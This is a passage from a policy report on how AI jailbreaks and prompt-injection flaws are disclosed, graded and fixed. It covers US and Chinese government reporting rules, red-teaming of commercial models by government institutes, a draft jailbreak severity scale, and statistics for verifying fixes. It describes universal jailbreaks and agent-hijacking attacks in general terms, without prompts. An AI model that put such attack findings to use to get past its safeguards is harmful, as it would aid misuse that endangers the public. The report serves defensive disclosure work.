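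These terms are better than many developers offer, but they may cover few people. The promise appears in a section about evaluators who get free access from the company, which publishes its criteria for choosing them. Someone who found a jailbreak through an ordinary account might not qualify.

Federal proposals have focused on inspection by officials. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals before Congress in early December: Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside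 AI companies. These evaluators might find flaws that a company had missed or kept quiet about, but their presence wouldn't require the company to answer an outside researcher or stop it from closing the researcher's account.

Under the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). An auditor works under a contract with the company, so hiring one does not help a researcher who has no contract. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls, due by 31 January 2027, could still require a company to accept and answer reports from outsiders.

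## Why states want to hear first

Regulators and emergency offices receive most of the incident reports that the new laws require. Intelligence agencies and armed forces also want to learn of flaws early, so that they can protect their own networks, break into other countries' networks, or both. They often break in through flaws that the software's maker hasn't discovered. The US government also wants its AI companies to stay ahead of foreign rivals. In a June 2026 memo, the president told security agencies to work more closely with those companies and to guard their leading models from adversaries, according to *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

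### How the US government decides whether to keep a flaw

A zero-day is a flaw that the product's maker doesn't yet know about. Since 2010, US agencies that discover one have been supposed to put it through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP). "Equities" is government jargon for the interests each agency has at stake. The process was secret until 2014, when officials revealed it while denying a news report that the National Security Agency (NSA) had exploited a notorious flaw called Heartbleed for two years. Zetter, in *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*, describes how a case proceeds:

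1. The agency that found the flaw sends a description to the secretariat and recommends disclosing the flaw or keeping it.
2. The secretariat has one business day to notify the other agencies.
3. Those agencies have five days to say whether either choice would affect their work.
4. If the agencies can't agree, the review board votes.
5. If the decision is to disclose, the agency that found the flaw has seven business days to do so. If the decision is to keep it, the board looks at it again each year. It must reconsider within one business day if it learns that criminals or a foreign adversary are using the flaw.

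The board includes the NSA, the CIA, the FBI and the departments of Homeland Security and Commerce, and the NSA runs its secretariat, according to EPIC's *White House Vulnerability Review Charter Provides Process for Disclosing Tech Flaws* (2017). Companies have no seat on the board, as the law firm Wiley noted in *White House Releases New Charter for Disclosing Private Sector Cybersecurity Flaws*.

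Under the White House's revised 2017 charter, *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government*, agencies should disclose a flaw unless they have a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using it. The review board can also choose an option in between, such as telling some organisations how to protect themselves without revealing the flaw, or warning allied governments in secret.

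The White House's cybersecurity coordinator defended the process in a statement that Sauter (2017) reproduced in *Document*. The board weighs four kinds of interests: defence; intelligence and police operations; commerce; and relations with other countries. The coordinator argued that disclosing everything would be "unilateral disarmament", because criminals and hostile states would keep collecting flaws, and that American disclosures were unlikely to fix the flaws adversaries were using.

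This is a reasonable argument for keeping some flaws, but it doesn't show whether the agencies keep too many. Officials have said that the agencies disclose more than 90% of the flaws that go through the process. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* lists 39 disclosures for fiscal 2023, including 10 flaws reconsidered from earlier years. A flaw can therefore count as disclosed after agencies have had a year or more to use it. The appendix doesn't give the number of flaws kept, and the intelligence agencies don't record how many of the disclosed flaws the makers patched.

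The process also depends on agencies following it. Michael Daniel, a former White House cybersecurity adviser, told Zetter that until 2013 only the NSA was reviewing the flaws it knew about, and did so internally. Congress has since required annual reports, but the rest of the process is policy, which a president can change.

### Would the process work for a jailbreak?

The charter covers newly discovered vulnerabilities in "information systems and technologies", which is broad enough to include AI systems. A prompt injection that exposes someone's data fits that wording more easily than a jailbreak does.

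Suppose foreign hackers use a closed American model, and the NSA finds a universal jailbreak for it. The agency would gain little by keeping the jailbreak secret, because it could ask the developer for a version of the model with fewer safeguards. Foreign hackers can't do that, so the jailbreak would be worth much more to them. The agency might want to leave the jailbreak working so that it could watch what hostile users ask for. But it would probably need the developer's records, and the developer would then learn about the jailbreak anyway. If the board applied its own criteria, it should nearly always disclose such a jailbreak to the developer.

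Prompt injection is a harder case. If officials of a rival government use an AI agent to handle their email, anyone who can hijack the agent can spy on them. But the same flaw exposes every American who uses the agent. The board was set up to weigh this kind of conflict.

Disclosing a flaw in an open-weight model protects fewer people, so keeping it secret seems to do less harm, although Americans run unrepaired copies too. One of the charter's intermediate options would suit this case because the government could tell hosting companies what to filter without revealing the whole technique.

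The timetable would need to change, because six business days can pass before any vote and seven more before the developer hears of the flaw, and a developer may replace a model before the first yearly review. According to Zetter, agencies also needn't submit a flaw that they bought under a non-disclosure agreement or received from a foreign government under a memorandum of understanding. An agency that bought a jailbreak under a non-disclosure agreement could therefore keep it without a review. Because the published figures are only totals, outsiders can't tell whether the board has ever considered a flaw in an AI model.

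### China's two-day rule

The VEP covers flaws that reach the US government, while China also requires hardware and software companies to report flaws in their products to the government. They must notify the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days, whether they find a flaw themselves or hear about it from researchers. Three Chinese agencies issued the rules in July 2021, and they took effect that September, according to *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (Duan and Xie, 2021). Each report must identify the product and version and describe the vulnerability's technical characteristics and likely harm, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. A company that refuses to correct a violation of the rules, or whose violation has serious consequences, faces a fine of up to 500,000 yuan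 (roughly $70,000).

People and organisations that look for vulnerabilities face limits on what they can do with them:

- They may not publish before the maker has dealt with the problem. If they think earlier publication is necessary, they must assess the vulnerability with the maker and leave publication to the authorities.
- They may not release tools made for exploiting the vulnerability or deliberately exaggerate its danger.
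- During major national events, they need approval from the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, to publish at all.
- They may not give unpublished details to anyone abroad except the product's provider.

Some of this resembles ordinary coordinated disclosure. The main differences are the early notice to the state and the ban on telling most foreigners.

In *China Taking Control of Zero-Day Exploits*, Schneier (2021) wrote that anyone in China who finds a vulnerability must tell the government. Duan and Xie read China's rules more narrowly, as requiring only the product's provider to report vulnerabilities and encouraging others to do so.

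Alibaba's experience suggests that the ministry may expect more. In 2021 the company's researchers found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free component of much business software, and followed the normal practice of first telling the maker, in this case the American foundation that maintains it. The ministry then suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months, apparently because the company had not reported the flaw to the ministry directly and promptly, according to the Atlantic Council's *Dragon Tails* (2022). The ministry may have relied on a contract with Alibaba instead of the new rules.

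### Whether Chinese intelligence benefits

Cary and Del Rosso (2023), in *Sleight of hand*, traced where the reports go. The industry ministry must share them with the Ministry of Public Security and with China's national computer emergency team, which runs its own database. The organisations with access to that database include a Beijing office of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, and a company that has worked for the Chinese military. Intelligence officers can therefore probably see some vulnerabilities before the makers fix them. The Ministry of State Security also has its own database, to which 151 partner companies must together supply at least 1,955 vulnerabilities a year.

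The evidence about what the intelligence service does with the reports is weaker. In 2022 Microsoft found that hacking groups based in China were using more zero-days. It called the new rules a likely cause, but it had less than a year of data. In 2017 the security company Recorded Future found signs that the intelligence ministry was delaying publication of serious vulnerabilities so that its hackers could use them. That study predates the 2021 rules and covers the ministry's own database. After the study came out, the ministry removed the historical data from its website, which looks like an attempt to hide something.

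Cary and Del Rosso add evidence from the emergency team's public list of flaws in industrial equipment. The list grew by a few hundred entries a year from 2018 to 2020, but by only ten in 2022. If the industry ministry were passing reports on to manufacturers, the entries should have appeared once the manufacturers issued patches. One foreign company that reported its own flaws to the ministry said it received no reports in return and was hearing about far fewer flaws from China than before. One company's experience doesn't prove much, but it fits the fall in new entries.

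Defenders may also benefit, since Chinese security companies could use the reports to detect attacks before a patch exists, but Cary and Del Rosso couldn't confirm that these companies have access to them. It would still be surprising if an intelligence service that could see unpatched vulnerabilities never used them, given that American agencies keep some of the vulnerabilities they find secret.

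### How China handles flaws in AI models

China has begun to build a separate system for AI. In December 2025 a research academy under the industry ministry opened a database in which it plans to collect and verify vulnerabilities in AI products, according to a notice republished by the brokerage Webull. In April 2026 the intelligence ministry's database reported a surge of AI-related vulnerabilities over ten days in late March, according to Trivium China's *China's vulnerability database flags surge in AI security flaws* (2026). Flaws in OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, were a particular worry. In May the national computer emergency response team announced a programme of AI cybersecurity testing, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Computer Network Emergency Response Technical Team announced initiative on AI cybersecurity*.

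It is unclear whether the two-day rule covers jailbreaks. If DeepSeek had accepted that the two jailbreaks CERT/CC reported in 2025 were vulnerabilities, it might have had to notify the ministry. Nothing in DeepSeek's reply suggests that the rule influenced its answer, but the rule gives Chinese developers one more reason not to classify jailbreaks as vulnerabilities.

Other Chinese rules on the most advanced AI also rely on developers to inform the state. In an interview summarised in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, the law professor Zhang Linghan says these rules don't require regular adversarial testing and depend mainly on researchers' ethics and "timely reporting to the government".

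### Executive Order 14409 and Gold Eagle

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, ten days before his administration restricted Fable 5. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the treasury secretary 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" in consultation with the NSA, CISA and the national cyber director. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can take part voluntarily. The clearinghouse is supposed to coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities, confirm them, and help decide which to patch first.

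That task concerns flaws in ordinary software, including the many that AI tools now find. The order doesn't mention jailbreaks, which usually have no patch for a clearinghouse to distribute. Another part provides for classified tests of models' hacking abilities and lets developers give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Officials might find jailbreaks during that period, but the order has no procedure for reporting them. It also doesn't protect good-faith researchers, although it directs the attorney general to prioritize hacking cases that involve AI.

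A July 2026 bill (U.S. Senate, 2026) comes closer to covering jailbreaks because its definition of an AI security vulnerability lists attacks on a model's safety mechanisms as an example. However, the weakness must also let a third party subvert the system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. Jailbreaking a chatbot to get weapons advice arguably subverts its integrity, but a developer could dispute that.

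The White House launched the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, on 14 July (Mayer Brown, 2026). Officials said it was already receiving vulnerabilities from several industries (Inside Privacy, *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse*). The announcement left basic questions open, including how companies would join and how the government would protect sensitive reports (Consumer Finance Monitor, *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse*, 2026). Experts thought the government's promises were overblown, but they expected some help in deciding what to patch (Geller, *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, 2026).

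In October Trump announced another body, the Super Intelligence Force, to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, infrastructure operators and civil society. Geller (2026) wrote in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that CISA was "nowhere to be seen" in the project. The omission is odd because CISA already helps companies and researchers coordinate disclosures. Unlike the NSA, it also doesn't spy, so finders have less reason to fear that it would keep a flaw for its own use.

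### Governments that find the flaws themselves

Britain's AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, CAISI, learn about flaws early by testing models from Anthropic and OpenAI under voluntary arrangements. The companies provide internal tools and details of their safeguards, according to the AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. The institute says its work is meant to help governments understand the risks of AI and help developers make their systems more secure.

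Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* summarises what the companies reported in 2025. CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent used two previously unknown vulnerabilities and could have let an attacker impersonate the user. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

The British institute tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. Its testers had versions of the models that would answer harmful requests, and they could read the reasoning of the system that monitors conversations. They found more than a dozen vulnerabilities, and OpenAI changed its product, its policy enforcement and the training of its classifiers. Both institutes also tested successive versions of the classifiers that protect Anthropic's models. They found universal jailbreaks and other weaknesses, and Anthropic changed the design.

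These cases are good evidence that a government can learn of a flaw early and help fix it. But the accounts come from the companies, which decide what to publish and can withdraw the government's access. CAISI is also part of the Commerce Department, which issued the Fable 5 order and has a seat on the VEP board. A developer that fears a similar order may show CAISI less.

### Should a finder tell the government early?

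Governments can use an early warning in some ways that a developer can't. Their weapons scientists can use classified knowledge to judge whether a model's answer about a pathogen is dangerous. Their intelligence agencies may know whether anyone hostile is already using the flaw. Governments can also warn several developers at once. These advantages matter most for a universal jailbreak that gives serious help with a weapon, because the public bears the risk and the developer has reasons to rate the finding as minor.

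But early notice also tells an organisation about an unrepaired flaw that it may want to exploit. Cary and Del Rosso oppose copying the Chinese system, even for defensive purposes. They point out that the US government has neither the authority nor the capacity to defend private networks. In 2018 and 2019 the time between a report and a patch was nine days, which left officials little chance to help. A central store of vulnerabilities would also be a target for foreign spies. The developer of a closed AI model can sometimes act within a day, which leaves the government even less time. If officials respond to a finding by shutting a product down, other developers may try to withhold findings from them.

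Telling an evaluation institute about a jailbreak therefore seems worth the risk when the jailbreak could contribute to mass deaths. The institute can check how serious the flaw is, and both existing institutes have a record of helping with repairs. For most other flaws, there is little reason to tell a security agency before a fix exists.

On a plain reading, the VEP charter applies to any new vulnerability the US government learns about, so a report to CAISI could go before a board that includes the CIA. A finder who reports to CAISI should tell the developer at the same time, because the board has much less to decide if the developer already knows.

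### When the finder and the developer are in different countries

CERT/CC's handling of the 2025 jailbreaks shows how national rules can disrupt a coordinated disclosure. CERT/CC told DeepSeek about the jailbreaks on 6 March but didn't tell X until 8 April. If DeepSeek had treated them as vulnerabilities covered by the Chinese rules, it would have had to report them to the ministry by about 8 March. The Chinese government would then have had the techniques a month before CERT/CC told X.

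Suppose the four models affected by the universal jailbreak are three closed American models and an open-weight Chinese one. If a finder in London tells the Chinese developer, the Chinese government may know two days later, while the American companies are still working on a defence. The finder could wait until the American companies are ready before telling the Chinese developer, but that developer could fairly object that its customers, some of them outside China, were left exposed for longer.

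A finder in Shanghai has fewer choices. If the jailbreak counts as a vulnerability, the finder is allowed to tell each American developer about its own model, but not to tell CERT/CC, CAISI or the British institute, because none of them provides the product. A single report naming all four models could also break the rules, because it would tell each foreign company about flaws in its competitors' products. The safest course would be to send four separate reports, with no foreign coordinator to connect them.

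These restrictions could affect a growing number of findings, including flaws in ordinary software. The Chinese developer Zhipu reported that its GLM-5.3 model had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects (SC Media, *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities*, 2026). Research teams also work across borders. In November 2026, researchers at universities in Finland and China announced 63 weaknesses, 25 of them critical, in technology meant to protect data against future computers (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount*, 2026). Under the 2021 rules, a Chinese member of such a team might commit an offence by discussing an unpublished vulnerability with a Finnish colleague.

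American rules can also interfere with disclosure. Cary and Del Rosso cite the Atlantic Council's finding that vulnerability reports from certain foreign companies fell significantly after the United States put those companies on a trade restriction list. The drop came before China's rules took effect.

A company that sells software in both China and the European Union must tell the Chinese ministry about a vulnerability within two days and, if an attacker is exploiting it, warn European authorities within 24 hours. The company can obey both rules, but officials in several countries may then know about the vulnerability before customers have a patch. If the United States also required early notice, a company selling in all three markets could no longer promise finders that it would keep their reports from governments until it had a fix.

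## Whether a jailbreak can be graded and fixed like a software flaw

Coordinated disclosure depends on a fix that both the finder and the developer can recognise. With a jailbreak, they may disagree about whether a fix is possible, how serious the flaw is, and who should decide. If developers can't repair jailbreaks, they gain little from hearing about them privately, and finders have little reason to delay publishing.

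### Google's doubts and the reply

According to Brown and Jaycox, Google argues that a jailbreak typically affects only the user's own session and that fully mitigating jailbreaks may be infeasible. Google's (2023) rules for AI bugs directed reports of forbidden content in that session to a separate channel. SecurityWeek reported that the company still doesn't think a bounty is the right format for content problems.

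Piao and colleagues offer a comparison that supports Google. Nobody expects the maker of a spell-checker to stop it from correcting an abusive letter. The comparison holds for a chatbot that swears on request, because it too adds almost nothing the user couldn't have written. It doesn't hold for a model that explains how to attack a power station to someone who couldn't have worked it out alone. The people at risk from such an attack are also outside the session, so a developer that looks for harm only inside the session will miss the harm to them.

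Google's argument about feasibility is stronger. In June 2026 Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, proved that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every possible prompt, according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* His proof extends Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which concern the limits of what any fixed set of mathematical rules can prove. Anthropic also thinks it is probably impossible to make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and accepts that software vulnerabilities are generally easier to find and patch than jailbreaks are. But the proof shows only that some prompt will get through, not how long an attacker would need to find it. A jailbreak that takes a skilled team months to find is much less dangerous than one that takes an afternoon.

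Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that developers can usually fix a jailbreak once they hear about it. *Rapid Response* (2024) gives this some experimental support. It tested ways to adapt a model's defences using a few examples of an attack. Two of the methods, one that retrains a filter and one that matches patterns in text, cut the attacks' success rate more than 15-fold after a single example of each attack strategy. The defences typically did worse against variants unlike the examples, and the model generally refused harmless questions more often afterwards.

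Companies have also made quick or sweeping repairs. OpenAI repaired ChatGPT Agent in one day, but this may not show that a jailbreak can be fixed like a software flaw. CAISI's attack also used ordinary software bugs, and fixing those might have been enough to stop it.

OpenAI's work with the British institute on biological safeguards is better evidence. From May to August 2025 the two teams met about weekly, and OpenAI strengthened its safeguards between rounds of attack, according to its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025). By the end, the testers needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal jailbreak. They also set off so many automatic warnings that OpenAI, which had switched off bans for the test, would probably have banned an ordinary user who tried the same thing.

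Sometimes a developer changes the whole defence. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic did this when government testers found a universal jailbreak too severe to patch. In another redesign, Anthropic added a check of the model's internal activity that takes little compute and passes only suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. The new system refused fewer harmless requests than the old one, and nobody had found a universal jailbreak for it when Anthropic described it.

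Testers have still found jailbreaks despite these improvements. The British institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had flagged, The Decoder reported. The institute also found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before its launch, according to the security vendor Penligent. OpenAI blocked the reported jailbreaks, but the institute expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

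In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Xander Davies reported that the time needed to break some models had risen over six months from ten minutes to seven hours. A model's general capability was only weakly related to its resistance, so the gains seem to come from work on safeguards, and more capable models won't necessarily be harder to break. Seven hours would deter a casual user but probably not a determined group.

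Developers can therefore usually block a reported technique, and sometimes many others like it, but they can't rule out new ones. Google's argument is a good reason not to promise a jailbreak-proof model, but a weak reason for refusing reports, because developers can't block techniques they don't know about.

### The draft severity scale

If developers can't block everything, they have to decide what to block first. Anthropic already distinguishes minor jailbreaks, which unlock only requests in its safety margin, from narrow ones that unlock a specific harmful behaviour and universal ones that unlock a whole range. In early July 2026 it published the draft scale that it had promised after the Fable 5 shutdown. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, or CJS, covers only jailbreaks that help with hacking. A grader scores each jailbreak on four axes:

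| Axis | What the grader asks | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Nothing new | Expert-level output, or much faster work for experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack does the technique work on? | A single vulnerability | Many different tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | How much skill and effort does an attack take once someone knows the technique? | Skilled prompting and many retries | One prompt, or success on the first or second try |
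| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker get the technique? | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public |

If a jailbreak scores zero for capability gain, the grader stops there and assigns it level 0 ("informational"). Otherwise the grader adds the four scores and converts the total to level 1 (low), 2 (medium), 3 (high) or 4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

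A grader may raise the calculated level, for example if no mitigation is likely soon or the jailbreak has already produced a critical vulnerability in widely used software, but may not lower it. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives examples from both ends of the scale. A public prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks gets a 4, and a harmless demonstration of a database attack, taken from common tutorials, gets a 0.

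Anthropic illustrates the zero rule with Log4Shell, the flaw in Log4j that Alibaba's researchers reported in 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have been severe because it gave an attacker something new. If the same jailbreak led a model to the flaw today, its capability gain would be zero because every scanner already detects Log4Shell.

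The rule makes sense for deciding what to block. A filter that stops Fable from finding Log4Shell today would inconvenience defenders without depriving attackers of anything. The capability axis also addresses the spell-checker comparison, because it separates a model that repeats what a user could easily get elsewhere from one that supplies real expertise.

But the zero rule gives whoever chooses the comparison a lot of influence over the score. Amazon's finding would probably score zero on Anthropic's comparison with weaker models. That comparison was limited to Amazon's examples, though, so we can't infer from it what the same technique might extract from Fable on harder problems. A grader should try the technique on harder problems before giving a zero and ending the scoring.

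The grade also depends on which other models count as existing tools. Anthropic includes weaker AI models, but the draft doesn't specify whether a rival's model counts only as its developer supplies it, or also with its safeguards bypassed. Suppose a universal jailbreak works on four equally capable models. If bypassed models count, each developer could point to the other three and grade the jailbreak of its own model as zero, even though the attacker had no such help before finding the technique. The scale would work better if graders compared the jailbroken model with what attackers could do without that technique.

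Resilient Cyber has a different objection, based on experience with CVSS, the severity score for software flaws. For years US agencies set patching deadlines mainly by CVSS scores, which ignore whether attackers are using a flaw and whether they can reach the affected machine. CISA has now replaced that approach with one that considers such circumstances. Anthropic's draft has a similar gap, because the same jailbreak is far more dangerous in a model that controls a company's servers than in a customer service chatbot. The developer often can't know how each customer uses its model, so customers would have to do part of the grading, and Resilient Cyber doubts that most would.

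A grade is also useful only if it leads to action. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that someone is using to cripple power grids or banks, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms the severity. It hasn't set response times for the lower levels.

### Who should decide the grade

Shortly after Fable's launch, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it with a prompt, but Anthropic said this wasn't a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. A severity scale wouldn't resolve that dispute if Anthropic alone decided whether a finding qualified for a grade.

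Anthropic is drafting its scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which also develop AI models. The newsletter Resilient Cyber argues that a scale controlled by the companies it applies to will lack credibility, and that a body with wider membership should run it. It favours OWASP, a software security organisation that is developing a broader score for AI vulnerabilities. The newsletter's author is a founding member of that project, so he isn't neutral about where the scale should go, but his point about credibility doesn't depend on choosing OWASP.

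Other scoring systems don't all measure the same thing. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes a 0-to-10 score for ranking jailbreaks. For some topics, software checks how much dangerous technical detail an answer contains, and 0DIN accepts the jailbreak for its bounty if the result reaches 70%. This check is quick and consistent, but it can't show whether the attacker could have found the same details elsewhere.

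The best-developed proposal for an independent grader is Coordinated Flaw Disclosure, which Cattell and colleagues put forward in 2024. It would give finders a right of appeal. It defines a flaw as unexpected model behaviour outside the system's stated intent and scope, so a developer would first have to publish both. The intent might include a measurable promise, such as a maximum error rate, and the scope would list known problems that the developer couldn't or wouldn't fix within a year.

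A finder would then submit sample inputs and the outputs that the model shouldn't have produced. The developer would check that the samples supported the report and decide whether they breached its published intent. It could reject the report if the behaviour was out of scope or the samples were statistically biased. The finder could appeal either kind of rejection to a panel of independent adjudicators. If the developer's evidence was too sensitive to show the finder, the panel could examine it in private. If that evidence didn't refute the report, the panel could recognise the flaw and start the developer's repair process.

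Cattell and colleagues cite precedents in security. MITRE handles disputes about CVE numbers, and the bounty platforms HackerOne and Bugcrowd have mediation or appeals procedures. A panel would be especially useful for jailbreaks of closed models, because often only the developer can verify the report, and the developer has an interest in the result. In the Fable dispute, a panel could have examined Amazon's report and Anthropic's comparison tests together, though it couldn't have forced the government to accept its conclusion.

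One weakness of the proposal is that each developer writes the standard for judging its own model. A developer that promises little has few promises to break, as in Cattell and colleagues' example of a language model whose developer says the model has no protections and puts prompt injection out of scope. To limit this, they would automatically bring widespread uses into scope, even those the developer hadn't planned for. For a jailbreak that could contribute to mass deaths, a published minimum standard that applied to every developer would be better.

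An appeal could also take too long. A dispute over bias can wait while the panel collects a fair sample, but a developer shouldn't leave a dangerous jailbreak working while the panel argues about whether it is level 2 or level 3. The developer could block the technique with a provisional filter and remove the filter if the panel found the report unconvincing.

### How many tests show that a jailbreak is fixed?

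A model's answers to the same prompt vary, so testing a jailbreak gives a success rate, which becomes more reliable with more trials. Suppose a developer adds a filter, tries the reported jailbreak 300 times and fails every time. If the jailbreak's true success rate were *p*, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%. The developer can therefore be 95% confident only that the jailbreak works no more than about 1% of the time. By the "rule of three", the 95% upper limit on the success rate after *n* trials without a success is roughly 3 divided by *n*.

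A success rate of 1% may sound low, but an attacker can try again. The chance of at least one success in 100 independent tries is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Larger tests allow stronger claims:

| Trials without a success | Upper limit on the success rate, at 95% confidence | Chance of at least one success in 100 independent tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% | Over 99.9% |
| 300 | About 1% | 63% |
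| 3,000 | About 0.1% | About 10% |
| 30,000 | About 0.01% | About 1% |

If one of the 300 trials got through, the developer could truthfully report that its filter blocked 99.7% of attempts, but the upper limit on the jailbreak's success rate would rise to about 1.6%. Anthropic reported that its new classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but did not give the number of trials, so outsiders can't calculate the limit.

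The same arithmetic helps explain why Google's staff struggled to reproduce some reports. If a behaviour appears once in a hundred attempts, staff need about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it. CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent was much easier to check because it worked about half the time. If OpenAI's repair had changed nothing, the chance of ten failures in a row would have been about one in a thousand. A few retries were therefore enough to show that the repair had some effect, but showing that the attack almost never works would take hundreds or thousands.

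These calculations assume that attempts are independent, but real attempts are not. An attacker learns from a refusal and changes the wording, so the tenth try may be more likely to succeed than the first. The developer can also learn from failed attempts and ban the account. OpenAI trained its later model GPT-6 Astra to be more cautious with users it has flagged as potentially high risk, so an attacker's early failures could make later attempts harder. The true chance of success in 100 tries could therefore be well above or below 63%.

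An average over many requests can also mislead. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's 8.5% failure rate could mean that every request gets through about one time in twelve, so an attacker who keeps retrying will nearly always succeed. It could also mean that 8.5% of the requests always get through and the rest never do. Retrying would then be useless, but an attacker who wanted one of the unprotected tasks would succeed on the first try. The two cases would call for different repairs, and the average alone doesn't show which one applies.

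A developer also needs to test more than the original prompt. Even if that prompt fails three hundred times, this is weak evidence that other wordings will fail. Testing random variations would help, but it may miss the ones the filter handles worst, which attackers will look for.

A later version of a model may bring back a jailbreak that was fixed, so Cattell and colleagues want developers to keep the examples from each accepted report and rerun them periodically. OpenAI already does some of this. According to its account of GPT-5.6's safeguards, it reproduces, mitigates and retests reported jailbreaks. It then tested Astra against jailbreaks from earlier periods.

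Outside confirmation that a fix works is harder to get. After the British institute broke GPT-5.5's safeguards, OpenAI updated them several times, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from verifying the final version. OpenAI may well have blocked the jailbreak, but users had to rely on the company's own tests.

### Why nobody can repair an open-weight model after release

Anthropic could respond to Amazon's report by adding a classifier because Fable runs on systems where the company controls what reaches the model. Someone who downloads an open-weight model runs it on their own machine and chooses which filters to use, if any. The developer can publish a safer version but can't make anyone switch to it.

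Sudo's users also had to install a patch themselves, but they had good reason to, because the flaw put their own machines at risk. With a jailbreak of an open-weight model, the person running it may be the attacker, who would want to keep the old version. This is mainly a problem for deliberate misuse. In a prompt injection, the user is the victim, so someone who runs an open-weight agent to handle their email would probably want an update that made it harder to hijack.

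Attackers may not need a clever jailbreak if they target open-weight models. Davies reported that these models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed systems, and someone with a copy can also remove its safeguards through further training.

It therefore makes little sense to judge an open-weight model by how quickly its developer responds to jailbreaks. The developer should assume that someone will remove the safeguards, and decide before release whether the model would be too dangerous without them.

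An open-weight release can also lower the grades of jailbreaks in closed models. Once anyone can download a model with a certain hacking ability, a jailbreak that unlocks the same ability in a closed model gives attackers little that is new. Its grade on Anthropic's scale could fall to level 0. Blocking the jailbreak would then achieve little, but the danger would remain because attackers could still get the ability from the open model.

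### Evidence that would settle the dispute

Developers could publish how many jailbreak reports they confirmed, how long they took to block each technique and how often it still worked afterwards. They would need to give the number of trials and include variations they hadn't used to build the filter. They should also report how many harmless requests the filter blocked, because a model that refused everything would have a perfect fix rate. If new variations kept working almost as often as the original, Google's doubts would look justified. If expert testers needed more and more time to find the next universal jailbreak, without a large rise in false alarms, the case for treating jailbreaks as repairable would be much stronger.

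A shared test would make companies' figures easier to compare. MLCommons, which publishes AI benchmarks, has proposed measuring how often a model answers acceptably in ordinary use and under attack, with the same evaluators for every model. A model that fell from 95% to 75% would have a "resilience gap" of 20 percentage points. But the benchmark uses publicly known attacks, which developers could prepare for, so testers would also need private ones.

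The developer, a rival, a government institute and an independent security expert could each grade the severity of the same findings without seeing the others' scores. Piao and colleagues checked their own work in a similar way. Two of them separately classified 100 passages from companies' policies, and their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.816, where 1 is perfect. If jailbreak graders agreed nearly as well, governments and companies could reasonably use the severity scale to decide when to act. But a single grade would be poor grounds for withdrawing a model if graders often differed by two levels.

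The same exercise could test whether developers grade their own models more leniently, by having them grade some findings with the model's name hidden and others with it visible. Staff might still recognise their own model from its style. It would be easier to start with hacking, because only a few people should see answers about biological weapons. Amazon's report on Fable is an obvious candidate, because Anthropic, Amazon and the US government have already reviewed the evidence.

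## How long a finding should stay secret

Nobody has settled how long finders should wait before they publish a flaw in an AI model. Rich Mirch kept the sudo flaw private for 90 days, while Amazon's finding about Fable 5 reached the White House within three days of the model's release. The right delay depends mainly on how fast the developer can act and how likely someone else is to find the flaw in the meantime. Researchers have studied both questions for ordinary software, though most evidence predates today's AI models.

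### Why a developer may take too long

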